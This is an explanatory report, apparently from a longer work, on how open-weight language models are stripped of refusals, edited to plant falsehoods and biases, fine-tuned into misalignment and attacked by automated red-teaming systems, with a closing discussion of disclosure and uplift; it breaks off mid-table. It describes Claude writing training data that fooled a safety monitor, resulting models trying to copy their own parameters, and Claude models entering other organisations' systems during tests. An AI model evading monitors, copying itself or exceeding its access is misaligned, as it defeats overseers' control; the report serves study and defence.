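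These figures don't show a decline, because the 2025 search also included looser terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock", which can pick up models that still have their safeguards. Neither figure is limited to refusal ablation, since people also call fine-tuned models "uncensored". Both probably count some models several times, because uploaders often share compressed copies of the same one.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways to evade regulation. Unaltered models already complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the altered models complied with 80.0%.

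Model size made little difference, and some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as models with 70 billion. More than half of the repositories used a file format designed for consumer hardware, so a personal computer is enough for many users.

The 20 most popular providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. Download counts are an imperfect measure of users because one person may download the same model repeatedly, and Hugging Face hides or doesn't track counts for some repositories.

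Until recently, people who wanted such a model generally had to run it themselves. In October 2025 *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that only one of the 529 models on a major marketplace for cloud access to models was uncensored. Commercial services have since appeared. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a startup in Palo Alto, California, that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026 the startup launched a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released earlier that month, without many of the usual safeguards. People who use a service like this need neither a powerful computer nor technical skill.

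### The dispute over making them

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a removal tool called Heretic, calls safety alignment "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何's (2026) Chinese-language summary of the article, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Download counts can't settle that, because they don't record what people do with a model.

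Researchers have uses for models that don't refuse. They may want to simulate hostile behaviour, study biases that a refusal would hide or, like Isaac and Gervais, check whether a model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about the free distribution of these models but accepts that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

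Another argument is that models over-refuse, meaning they decline harmless requests that look harmful. In Young's study, 41 of the 42 altered models refused significantly fewer of 350 harmless prompts after removal. Over-refusal can do damage. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face with tens of thousands of automated actions. The company used a Chinese open model for its defence because the guardrails on American models got in the way, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). This is a good argument for giving defenders models that refuse less, but a weaker one for giving everyone models that refuse almost nothing.

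The word "censorship" fits best when a company or state has trained a model to avoid political subjects, which Ball and Hackemann argue some have begun to do. Refusal ablation may let users of such a model get answers. But it targets refusals, so a model that has learned an official version of events may keep repeating it. Young cites a study in which a bias that varied with the writing system remained after the refusals were gone.

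Opponents object mainly to the distribution of models whose refusals have already been removed. Woodward calls these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a large difference between that and offering altered models to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warns that people, whatever their intentions, can now get nearly the best AI capabilities with no guardrails. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks and points out that nobody can control a model after its release.

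Weidmann's description seems incomplete, because Stokel-Walker found altered models on Hugging Face whose makers market them for offensive hacking. The makers of one claim it has produced working ransomware. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for such purposes, but it is less clear how they apply to a model that has only had its refusals removed.

Both sides have commercial interests. The Palo Alto startup profits from selling unrestricted models, and CrowdStrike from selling protection against attacks. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open-weight models are at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. That is a reason to ask for evidence of harm, but it doesn't address Woodward's point about distribution.

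His point also applies to the benefits. A security researcher who can put an altered model to good use can often make one privately, as a skilled criminal can. Ready-made models make the most difference to people without those skills, including ordinary users who are tired of needless refusals and would-be attackers.

Andy Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." He reportedly wants something between models that developers control completely and models with almost every limit removed. He calls for research into how to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

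Refusal ablation in its present form is too imprecise to remove only one kind of refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals to give professional advice and refusals to help with crimes both fell sharply. Someone who alters a model this way to get franker legal advice will also make it much more willing to help with a crime.

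## Editing what a model knows and values

Model editing changes the content of a model's answers, whereas refusal ablation changes whether it answers a request. Editing can replace a single fact or moral judgement while leaving most of the model's other behaviour unchanged. This makes it useful both to developers who want to fix a specific error and to attackers who want to introduce one.

### How an edit works

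A language model stores much of its factual knowledge in weight matrices, which are grids of parameters. Some of these work a little like lookup tables. When a model processes "The chancellor of Germany is", its earlier layers produce a vector that represents the subject, which researchers call the key. The matrix multiplies the key to produce a second vector, called the value, which pushes an older model towards the answer "Olaf Scholz".

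To update the answer to Friedrich Merz, an editor changes the matrix so that the same key returns a new value. If k is the key, v is the new value and W′ is the edited matrix, the condition is:

W′k = v

ROME, a widely used editing method, finds the layer that holds a fact and then writes a new key and value into it, as Chen, Huang and colleagues explain in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024).

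Suppose that keys and values have two numbers instead of thousands, and that the original matrix W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The key for the chancellor of Germany is (1, 0). The first row gives 1×1 + 2×0 = 1 and the second gives 3×1 + 1×0 = 3, so the matrix returns (1, 3), which stands for Scholz. If (4, 1) stands for Merz, the editor can change the rows to (4, 2) and (1, 1). This is the effect on that key and two others:

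| Key | Subject | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Chancellor of Germany | (1, 3) | (4, 1) |
| (0, 1) | A subject with a separate key | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 1) | A subject with an overlapping key | (3, 4) | (6, 2) |

The edit disturbs the subject whose key overlaps with the chancellor's. Real edits have side effects too. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that ROME planted the intended answer in Llama 3 8B 99% of the time, but only 42% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. WISE, a method that keeps edits in a separate memory, planted every intended answer and changed none of the answers to unrelated questions.

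Several studies also test "in-context editing", which puts the new information in the prompt. This changes no parameters, so nobody can spread the edit by sharing the model file.

### Repairs and their reverse

Besides correcting and updating facts, developers can use editing to replace harmful answers with safe ones. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NDSS security conference, Gong, Ran and colleagues tested an editing method designed for this. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 64% of their test questions before the edit and 8% after it. But when the researchers fine-tuned the edited model on ten harmful examples, the figure rose to 82%. An edit like this can protect a model from ordinary users, but someone who has its parameters can undo the protection.

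Reducing bias works the same way. If a model assumes that the weakest pupil in a maths class is a girl, a developer can try to change its answer to "unknown". Chen and colleagues made the reverse edit to test how easily an attacker could introduce bias.

They also planted falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. With ROME, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer 90% of the time for everyday subjects and 52% of the time for specialised scientific ones. It usually repeated the everyday falsehoods even when the question was reworded. When the researchers asked what immunisations contain, instead of vaccines, the model still gave an answer that matched the planted falsehood in 72% of cases.

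Planting racial stereotypes in the same model raised its rate of biased answers to questions about those stereotypes from 15% to 100%. Planting one sexist sentence made the model give more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well.

Editing can change how a model acts as well as what it asserts. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited AI agents to make either ethical or unethical choices. In one scenario, a student discussing a group project can either credit the others or exaggerate their own part. Editing the parameters of nine open-weight models reliably produced whichever choice the researchers wanted, and a single edit could also shift a model's moral judgements in other scenarios.

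With closed models, Huang and colleagues could only use prompts, and newer models often resisted the harmful ones. That resistance does little to protect an open-weight model, because someone can edit its weights directly. Huang and colleagues promised to give their full set of test scenarios only to vetted researchers, although they also announced a public release of their code, dataset and results.

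### Why a planted answer is hard to notice

A planted falsehood is harder to detect than missing refusals, which a tester can discover with almost any harmful question. The falsehood appears only when someone asks about its subject, and people usually ask because they don't know the answer.

Standard tests do little to reveal harmful edits. Chen and colleagues found that one malicious edit to Llama 3 8B changed its scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Using ROME to correct a real error lowered one of those scores by 2.5 points, so a user comparing scores might have trusted the maliciously edited model over the corrected one. Mao and colleagues also saw little change in general scores, even though ROME had disturbed many unrelated facts. Broad tests probably cover too few of the affected subjects to detect the damage.

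The company Mithril Security publicised this danger in 2023 with PoisonGPT, an altered model that it uploaded to Hugging Face disguised as an ordinary one. It wanted to show how someone could spread fake news to people who downloaded such a model. Hosting sites still distribute thousands of altered models, and most users can't easily find out what else an uploader changed.

### Which method does the most harm

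Gong and colleagues compared editing with fine-tuning and with changes to the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. They asked each model 50 harmful questions, used a classifier to count the harmful answers, and measured general ability with three standard tests. One of their fine-tuning methods used examples of harmful answers. The other, which they invented, used harmful and harmless requests but no harmful answers, and trained the model to represent the harmful requests internally as if they were harmless. The table gives the share of each model's answers that were harmful, for three of the models.

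| Change | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 30% |
| System prompt | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning with harmful answers | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning without harmful answers | 83% | 68% | 69% |
| Editing | 65% | 55% | 74% |

Fine-tuning with harmful answers did the most damage to all three. Editing was less reliable than these figures suggest. In tests on three other models, it worked on Llama 2 7B but failed to make Beaver or Mistral much more harmful, and it often reduced their general ability. Changing the system prompt usually had little effect, although one hostile prompt raised Mistral's rate of harmful answers from 64% to 90%.

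This ranking applies only to making models comply with harmful requests. Gong and colleagues didn't test planting falsehoods, which may take only a single edit. A regulator who concluded from their results that editing is the lesser threat would overlook this use, the one editing is best suited to.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment*, published at the 2026 ACL conference on language technology, examined fine-tuning in more detail but did not test editing. Zhang and colleagues applied six fine-tuning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B and Gemma 2 9B, using 390 unsafe questions with answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 1,900 other unsafe questions and used a vote among three language models to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. The vote agreed with human judgement on 84% of a sample of 200 answers.

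The most harmful method was ORPO, which trains a model to imitate one answer and to prefer it over another. It raised the average share of unsafe answers from 29% to 75%. For Gemma 2, ORPO raised the share from 2% to 80%, and imitation training that adjusted all the parameters raised it to 51%. Four methods that train a small add-on to imitate unsafe answers never pushed it above 11%, so a developer who had tried only those four would have greatly overrated Gemma 2's safeguards.

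### How well realignment works

Realignment means training a misaligned model to behave safely again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best method was DPO, which trains a model to prefer safer answers but doesn't make it imitate them. On a version of Llama 3.1 that had been misaligned using ORPO, DPO reduced unsafe answers by 76 percentage points, to almost none, but general ability fell by about 9 points. On a version misaligned using LoRA, one of the most common fine-tuning methods, DPO made no difference to safety.

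A company that downloads an untrusted model usually won't know how someone misaligned it, so it can't easily choose the right repair. Realigning every model as a precaution could also backfire. Certain repairs raised the share of unsafe answers by as much as 40 percentage points in some versions of Gemma 2 that had largely resisted misalignment.

Gong and colleagues developed a repair that pulls a model's internal response to harmful requests back towards that of the original model. Using only 50 harmful requests, it reduced the share of questions that received harmful answers from 90% to zero in a version of Llama 2 7B. Mistral stayed at about 80%, which the researchers attribute to its weak original safety training. The method requires a copy of the original model, and a user who has one could simply go back to it, so the repair is more useful to a company that sells fine-tuning and wants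 to restore safety without losing what a customer's training added.

Neither study tried to repair planted facts. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to correct a false answer about vaccines.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behavior starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this with data such as insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which training on risky financial data raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%.

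The harm is broad but varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. They also found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions. When they varied the training schedule, they found no convincing case of a model learning the narrow task equally well with less of the wider harm.

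This may happen because the training strengthens a general trait, such as the "toxic persona" feature that earlier research found in emergently misaligned models. Such a trait would affect answers about medicine or politics as well as finance. The spread of bias after a single sexist edit looks similar, though nobody has shown that it has the same cause.

Emergent misalignment makes it hard to tell a repair from an attack by the change someone intended to make. A company that fine-tunes a financial assistant on poor advice by mistake could end up with a model as dangerous as one made by an attacker who deliberately chose the same data or generated it with software.

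Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety, and so can attempts to repair it. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 mathematics problems, its share of harmful answers rose from 2% to 10%. They then tried to repair the model by training it on 1,000 instructions with safe answers, but the share rose to 61%. Their other repair method brought it back to 2%. Someone reviewing only the training data would probably have approved the repair that failed. Anyone who changes a model therefore needs to test it afterwards on subjects well beyond the one they meant to change.

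### How a user could detect an edit

The simplest check is to verify a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it. A developer can publish a hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. If a downloaded copy produces the same hash, it is almost certainly the file the developer released. However, many people use compressed or fine-tuned versions, which never match the original. A matching hash also doesn't rule out falsehoods that the developer put in the model.

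A user who has the original model can compare the two sets of parameters. A ROME edit should stand out because it changes only one matrix. But fine-tuning or compressing the model afterwards can change parameters throughout, which would make the edit much harder to find.

Without the original matrix, an investigator can look for traces in the edited one. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reasoned that a planted answer must leave an unusually strong pattern there. They used 600 matrices with known edits to adapt each model to read the planted answer from the matrix alone. The adapted models identified the answer for 99% of new ROME edits in GPT2-XL, a small older model, and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B.

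They could also reverse many edits by removing the strongest patterns from the matrix. At best, this restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, 80% in Llama 3 8B and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. These results are encouraging, but most tests involved a single edit by ROME or a close variant. Mao and colleagues still consider parameter edits difficult to reverse without the original model.

Behavioural tests work better when the user already suspects a particular fact. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) showed that classifiers could reliably tell whether a given fact had been edited, but left open how to tell whether a model had been edited at all. Mao and colleagues found that such detectors need training for each editing method and work poorly on methods they weren't trained on.

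Questions that combine several facts can provide another clue. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B repeated every fact planted with ROME, but its answers to questions that depended on several facts were consistent with the planted fact only 21% of the time. A model edited to name Merz as chancellor might still give Scholz's birthplace when asked where the chancellor was born. Unedited models make such mistakes too, and a genuine correction can leave the same inconsistency, so a mismatch is only a reason to investigate further.

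A hospital could check a model's answers about drugs and vaccines against a trusted reference, asking each question in several ways. But it couldn't check every subject its staff might raise, and an attacker would need to edit the model's answers on only one subject the hospital hadn't checked.

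## Automated red teaming: when testing produces attacks

Neither hospital staff nor a model's developer can think of every question that might expose a flaw in the model. Automated red teaming uses software to search for such questions. An input that gets past the model's safeguards in a test will usually get past them outside the test.

### How the loop works

The search begins with an attacker, usually a language model, proposing an input to the target, which is the model under test. A judge, often another language model, scores the target's response by how far it meets the attacker's goal. The attacker uses the result to try again, and the loop continues until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

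Repetition alone makes automated red teaming powerful. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. An attacker that learns from its failures can do better. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that an attacker that refined its attack step by step succeeded more often than one that started afresh each time, given the same number of queries.

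Software can also try more attacks than people can. Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found more than 100 million valid ways to combine them. Human testers have little time to try even the obvious combinations. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

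The judge is a weak point because the search favors whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge scores confident nonsense as a harmful answer, the search will produce a list of useless attacks. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with human labels on 600 responses. The judges counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, which made the models look safer than they were.

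When an automated red-teaming loop works, the attacks it finds are more sensitive than its code. The basic design has been public for years, and someone with only the code still needs a budget, a target and time to search, while someone with a list of working attacks can just copy one. The framework in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports the successful prompts alongside a safety rating, so anyone who receives its full results also receives the attacks.

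### From nonsense strings to reasoning models

In 2022 researchers used one language model to write test questions for another. In 2023 others used mathematical optimisation to find strings of characters that, when added to a request, made a model comply. These searches often needed access to the target's parameters and many queries, and the strings they found transferred poorly to other models. The strings were usually gibberish, which a simple filter could detect. Later methods had a language model rewrite its prompts in response to the target's answers, but researchers still supplied the strategies or built elaborate software around the attacker.

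Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, showed that much of this was no longer necessary. They gave one set of written instructions to each of four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The models then planned and held ten-turn conversations with nine target models without further help. Three language models, two of them also targets, judged the results on 70 harmful requests.

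The attackers obtained the most harmful grade of answer on all but two of the requests (97.14%). That figure counts a request as a success if any attacker got such an answer from any target, so it isn't the chance that a particular attack works. Success rates against individual targets ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the target. When the researchers put the same requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant one gave the most harmful grade of answer only about 4% of the time.

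By 2026 AI agents were also inventing search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to a target's parameters designed attack algorithms and tested them on an open-weight safety model. The best algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 50% or less for existing algorithms.

OpenAI went further and trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack. It mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page or file to divert an AI agent from its task. GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train against each other. The attacker earns a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

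Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. On scenarios from a 2025 public contest, it succeeded more often than the human contestants. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant model at the time. This use in training is the strongest argument for building such a tool, although Wallace and colleagues say the problem is far from solved.

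These systems also change what someone could steal. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) notes that some red-teaming methods store strategies for reuse, while others store whole attack algorithms or programs. A trained attacker model stores what it has learned in its parameters. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes attacker models with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models. A model of that size runs easily on a personal computer.

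### What an attack costs

Automation seems to raise the success rate of attacks as well as their speed. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attacks by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, generated successful attacks for an average of no more than $0.10 each. But a cheap attack may work on only one task, and a serious attacker needs something more dependable.

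FAR.AI's ranking, published in July 2026, measures how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area. Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, split equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, they tried every combination on a few requests first and ran the full set only on those that kept succeeding.

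| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two figures are minimums. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 attempts doesn't prove that none exists, but it limits how common they can be. The researchers converted that limit into a cost.

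Expertise still matters. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found, so a developer can learn where its safeguards are weak without hiring an expert.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested, but the full report supports a narrower claim because it counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. The cost estimates assume the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

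The true cost could be lower for the two strongest models, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. These attacks are more expensive to run but often work better on well-defended models. The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks made models less capable, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss disappeared as models improved.

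A ranking like this gives regulators and buyers a basis for comparison. Without one, they have mostly relied on each developer's own account. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare.

### When the search writes training data

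The loop can also search for data that changes a model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor that screens training data for harmful content. The monitor resembled those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against it.

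The researchers measured whether the data passed the monitor and whether a model fine-tuned on it became misaligned. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude, given enough attempts, achieved both in every run, and that the data also misaligned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-weight Qwen model. Some of the resulting models sought more autonomy, and in a few tests they tried to copy their own parameters.

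This was emergent misalignment produced on purpose. It shows that a clean data screen is weak evidence that the trained model will be safe, so screening can't replace testing the model itself.

Access to the monitor probably made the task much easier. An outsider wouldn't normally have it, but a company that sells fine-tuning reveals a little about how it screens data every time it accepts or rejects a customer's file. The company could reduce this risk by limiting repeated submissions and looking for customers who keep revising rejected files.

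Screening is one of several protections Anthropic uses, and Anthropic never deployed the misaligned models, so the experiment doesn't show that its protections as a whole would fail. Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest using such data to test and improve future monitors. The same data would be valuable to an attacker. Voss reports that Anthropic also withheld the monitor's instructions because they were based on an internal system.

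A similar search can repair models. In August 2026 Anthropic described using automated researchers to reduce alignment failures, and released the software. Someone could presumably make that software pursue a harmful goal by changing how it scored results, but they would still have to run the search, a step they could skip if they downloaded a finished set of misaligning data.

### When a test reaches real systems

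In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four similar accidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

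Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth only after learning that the search had missed some transcripts. A red team should therefore confirm that its test environment is isolated before it starts, and monitor connections while the test runs. Restricting who sees the results would not have prevented any of these incidents.

### Which failures a company can patch

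A company can patch a hosted model for all its users at once. In 2025 FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce them, as it reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

Outside testers can find more when they have more access to the system. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed, as part of ongoing tests against biological misuse. This kind of work seems to help. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best-protected models now take longer to break but still have vulnerabilities.

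Companies often block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak, but Timm and colleagues found that the idea behind it could still work in a new form. Progress in one area also may not carry over to others. Their expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but the newer model had about as many or more in the other four areas. A company needs to repeat the whole test after each major change, including the parts its previous model passed.

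The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next release but not the copies people already have. Giving the developer a few months' notice before publishing an attack, as is common in computer security, therefore protects much less than it does for a hosted model.

A jailbreak often adds little for someone who has an open-weight model's parameters, because they can remove its refusals. The bigger danger may be to other systems. A business may offer the model through its own website, where users can't alter it but can type in a jailbreak. Attacks can also transfer between models. The agents in *Claudini* developed algorithms on three small open models that also worked on a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. Before publishing attacks on an open-weight model, a red team should try them on hosted models too, and warn the companies whose models fail.

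### Separating method, findings and raw outputs

A red team can make its work useful to the public without publishing the attacks if it separates three kinds of material from the start.

| Material | What it includes | Who should normally get it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The general design of the search, the definition of success and the judge's error rates | Everyone |
| Findings | Which models failed, in which areas, how often and at what estimated cost | The developer first, then everyone |
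| Raw outputs | Working attacks, the harmful answers they produced and data that misaligns a model | The developer and a few vetted testers |

FAR.AI's release roughly follows this division. Its public report explains the method and gives the results but redacts details of the successful jailbreaks. The researchers gave the affected companies a full version before publication. Governments, AI safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers can now request the unredacted version.

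Some material is harder to classify, such as a trained attacker model. It looks like part of the method, but it can produce new attacks on demand, so it belongs with the raw outputs. OpenAI published a description of how it trained GPT-Red but considers the model too dangerous to share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*.

Scoring guides can be hazardous too. To recognise harmful answers, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken model's responses to build a guide for each request, listing the information a useful answer would contain. Such a detailed guide could help someone who had never seen the attack. A red team can publish the general scoring rules and withhold the guides for individual requests.

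Findings need enough detail for someone to act on them. *Agent Hacks Agents* points out that a record of successful attacks shows a defender that an agent failed, but not which condition made the failure possible. The developer needs that explanation, but the public version can name the general type of weakness and withhold the specifics until there is a patch, or omit them entirely if the weakness is in an open-weight model.

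How red teams record their findings affects how easily they can share them without sharing the attacks. The framework in *Securing the AI Agent* attaches to each finding the exact exchange that proves it. This is good evidence, but anyone sharing the finding must either share the attack too or edit it out by hand. It is safer to store each exchange in a separate, restricted archive under a reference number. The report can then cite the number, and the developer can look up the attack it has to fix.

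## Estimating what attackers gain and what defenders can do

A red team that withholds its attacks assumes that publishing them would help attackers. Nobody can measure this help, or uplift, exactly, but a rough estimate shows which assumptions the decision to withhold depends on.

### What to compare

A new technique helps attackers only to the extent that it improves on the best alternative they already have. For example, someone who wants help writing malicious software can already download a model that doesn't refuse such requests, jailbreak a closed model or hire a programmer.

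A reviewer should estimate uplift separately for skilled and unskilled attackers. A skilled attacker usually has a working alternative, so the new technique may save some time or money, or preserve more of the model's abilities. An unskilled attacker may have no alternative they can operate, so a technique that is easier to use can help them a great deal even if it is no more powerful than older ones.

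Cost and time matter most when they decide whether someone tries at all. Any ability the altered model loses reduces the uplift.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has found a new way to remove refusals from open-weight models and is deciding whether to publish it. The best existing method costs $500, takes a week and noticeably weakens the model. The new one costs $50, takes a day and leaves the model's abilities almost intact.

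Suppose 20 skilled and 1,000 unskilled people want to use an altered model for a serious attack in the coming year. The skilled people can all get a working model already, and 10% of them would succeed. With the new method, 11% would succeed because the model is more capable.

Only 5% of the unskilled people can get the existing method to work, and 2% of those would succeed in an attack. The lower cost and shorter time raise the 5% to 6%. The 2% stays the same because inexperience limits these attackers more than the model does.

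Publication also helps defenders. Developers can test their next models against the method, and security teams can use it to stop models from refusing their requests. Suppose these uses prevent 20% of the attacks.

| Expected attacks in a year | No publication | Paper only | Paper, then an easy tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| By skilled people | 20 × 10% = 2.0 | 20 × 11% = 2.2 | 20 × 11% = 2.2 |
| By unskilled people | 1,000 × 5% × 2% = 1.0 | 1,000 × 6% × 2% = 1.2 | 1,000 × 15% × 2% = 3.0 |
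| Total before defenders benefit | 3.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Total after defenders benefit | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

A paper alone enables 0.4 more attacks a year and lets defenders prevent about 0.7, so publication helps. The last column changes one assumption by supposing that somebody turns the paper into an easy-to-use tool. Then 15% of the unskilled people get a working model instead of 6%, and publication does more harm than good.

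The answer reverses when that share passes about 8%. No researcher could predict the share so precisely, but they could ask whether anyone is likely to build the tool, as enthusiasts did for refusal ablation.

Whether publication helps also depends on the share of attacks that defenders prevent. If only a paper is published, that share must exceed about 12%. Defenders may not reach it if the method works on models people have already downloaded.

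If other researchers would publish the same method in six months anyway, the researcher's decision affects only those six months. This reduces both the benefit and the harm, but either could still be larger. The example also counts every attack as equally bad. If one attack could kill thousands of people, a small rise in its probability could outweigh everything else in the table.

### Comparing models with a web search

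People often object that whatever a model reveals is already on the internet. In July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers published a pilot benchmark that tested this objection. They asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. For comparison, they used software to gather what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time.

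About a third of the responses gave real help beyond the search results. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. The researchers asked each question once and used no jailbreaks, so a persistent user could probably get more help.

Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those presented as research, although the technical content was the same. An unskilled person may therefore need only a plausible excuse, and a new jailbreak would help them only if it worked better than that.

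The two models that had already lost their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. For someone who can run such a model, a jailbreak for another model of similar ability adds almost nothing. A web search is the right baseline for people without access to unrestricted AI, and that group is shrinking.

The pilot graded text, and an attacker needs much more than text. Sceptics also point out that terrorists have tended to prefer cheap, simple and familiar tools. The researchers accept this but argue that a model run without safeguards on a private computer is becoming that kind of tool, and that no provider can monitor its use or suspend the user's account.

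### The safety gap

A laboratory can measure part of the risk directly before releasing a model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025), defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. FAR.AI also produced the jailbreak rankings.

One estimate of dangerous capability multiplies the share of dangerous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge. After refusal ablation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98% of requests about biological weapons and answered 74% of the biology questions correctly, so it scored 0.98 × 0.74 = 0.73. The original model complied with almost none of the requests and scored 0, so the safety gap, the difference between the two scores, is 0.73.

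The table shows the biology scores for five Llama models, calculated from the published rates. The fine-tuned versions were trained on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

| Model size (parameters) | With safeguards | After fine-tuning | After refusal ablation | Largest safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
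| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
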